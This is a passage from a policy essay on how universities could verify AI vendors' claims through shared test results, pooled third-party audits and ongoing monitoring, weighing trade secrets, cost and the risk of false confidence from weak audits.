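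Universities would need somewhere to keep the results. The shared index of completed HECVATs closed because many of its forms were out of date, and test results for AI services would become outdated faster. Each entry would need a date, a model version and a description of the settings. Universities should also make sure their contracts let them share results, since some vendors already forbid customers to share contract terms.

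An accredited auditor is the best choice for questions that customers can't answer from outside, such as whether a provider trains its models on customers' data or published only its most flattering test results. Customers could make an audit affordable by sharing the cost. If the 180 institutions that had acknowledged using the HECVAT by late 2024 split a $600,000 audit, each would pay about $3,300. The provider would still have to agree to the audit. Universities acting together might persuade a provider, but governments are in a better position to do so, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence.

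Most universities could reasonably start with their own tests, because they can do these now. They could then pool the results that apply elsewhere and ask for an outside audit when a product handles especially sensitive records.

### Trade secrets, cost and false confidence

Vendors often object that an audit would expose trade secrets, such as a model's internal workings and training methods. An auditor who serves several competitors could leak one company's ideas to another. But companies already show secret information to financial auditors and possible buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, in which auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, only some of them see the most sensitive material, and customers receive a summary.

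Software may also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, though so far only with small systems that customers don't use. Vendors have a much weaker case for keeping results secret. TalentClue might have good reasons to hide its ranking formula, but it could have done so and still told Barcelona Activa how often the platform returned women's profiles.

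Cost is a stronger objection. A start-up with a few university customers can't afford a $300,000 audit, and requiring one would leave the market to large companies. Interviews also take time. One of the experts consulted at Carnegie Mellon could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Kim and colleagues report suggestions for reducing the burden, such as auditing only high-risk systems, asking people only about the stages they know, and replacing some interviews with emails. A small vendor could also restrict what its product can read, which would leave less to audit.

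The most serious worry is that a poor audit may be worse than none, because buyers stop checking for themselves. Accountants have noticed this risk in their own work, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* advises those who inspect each other's firms to look for problems as the number of SOC 2 reports grows. The accusations against Delve, even if false, show how hard it would be for a customer to recognise an audit that never really happened. Companies can also learn to satisfy a checklist that never changes.

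Supporters of auditing accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues want each report to include its level of assurance, its scope and anything the auditor could not see, so that readers don't mistake a three-week test for a guarantee. They would also let auditors choose their own methods and keep some test questions secret. Kim and colleagues suggest that publishing reports regularly might discourage companies from treating audits as a formality. Publication would also help other auditors spot weak work, although companies might then agree only to audits they expected to pass.

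Certification can't replace testing an AI system while it is in use. A CFO Dive article on businesses' growing use of AI agents quotes a warning that maintaining confidence will require "continued monitoring, testing and human accountability". A university can act on this without waiting for better audits. When a vendor supplies a report, staff can record the model version, settings and connected tools it covered, and stop relying on it as evidence of how the assistant behaves once any of these changes.
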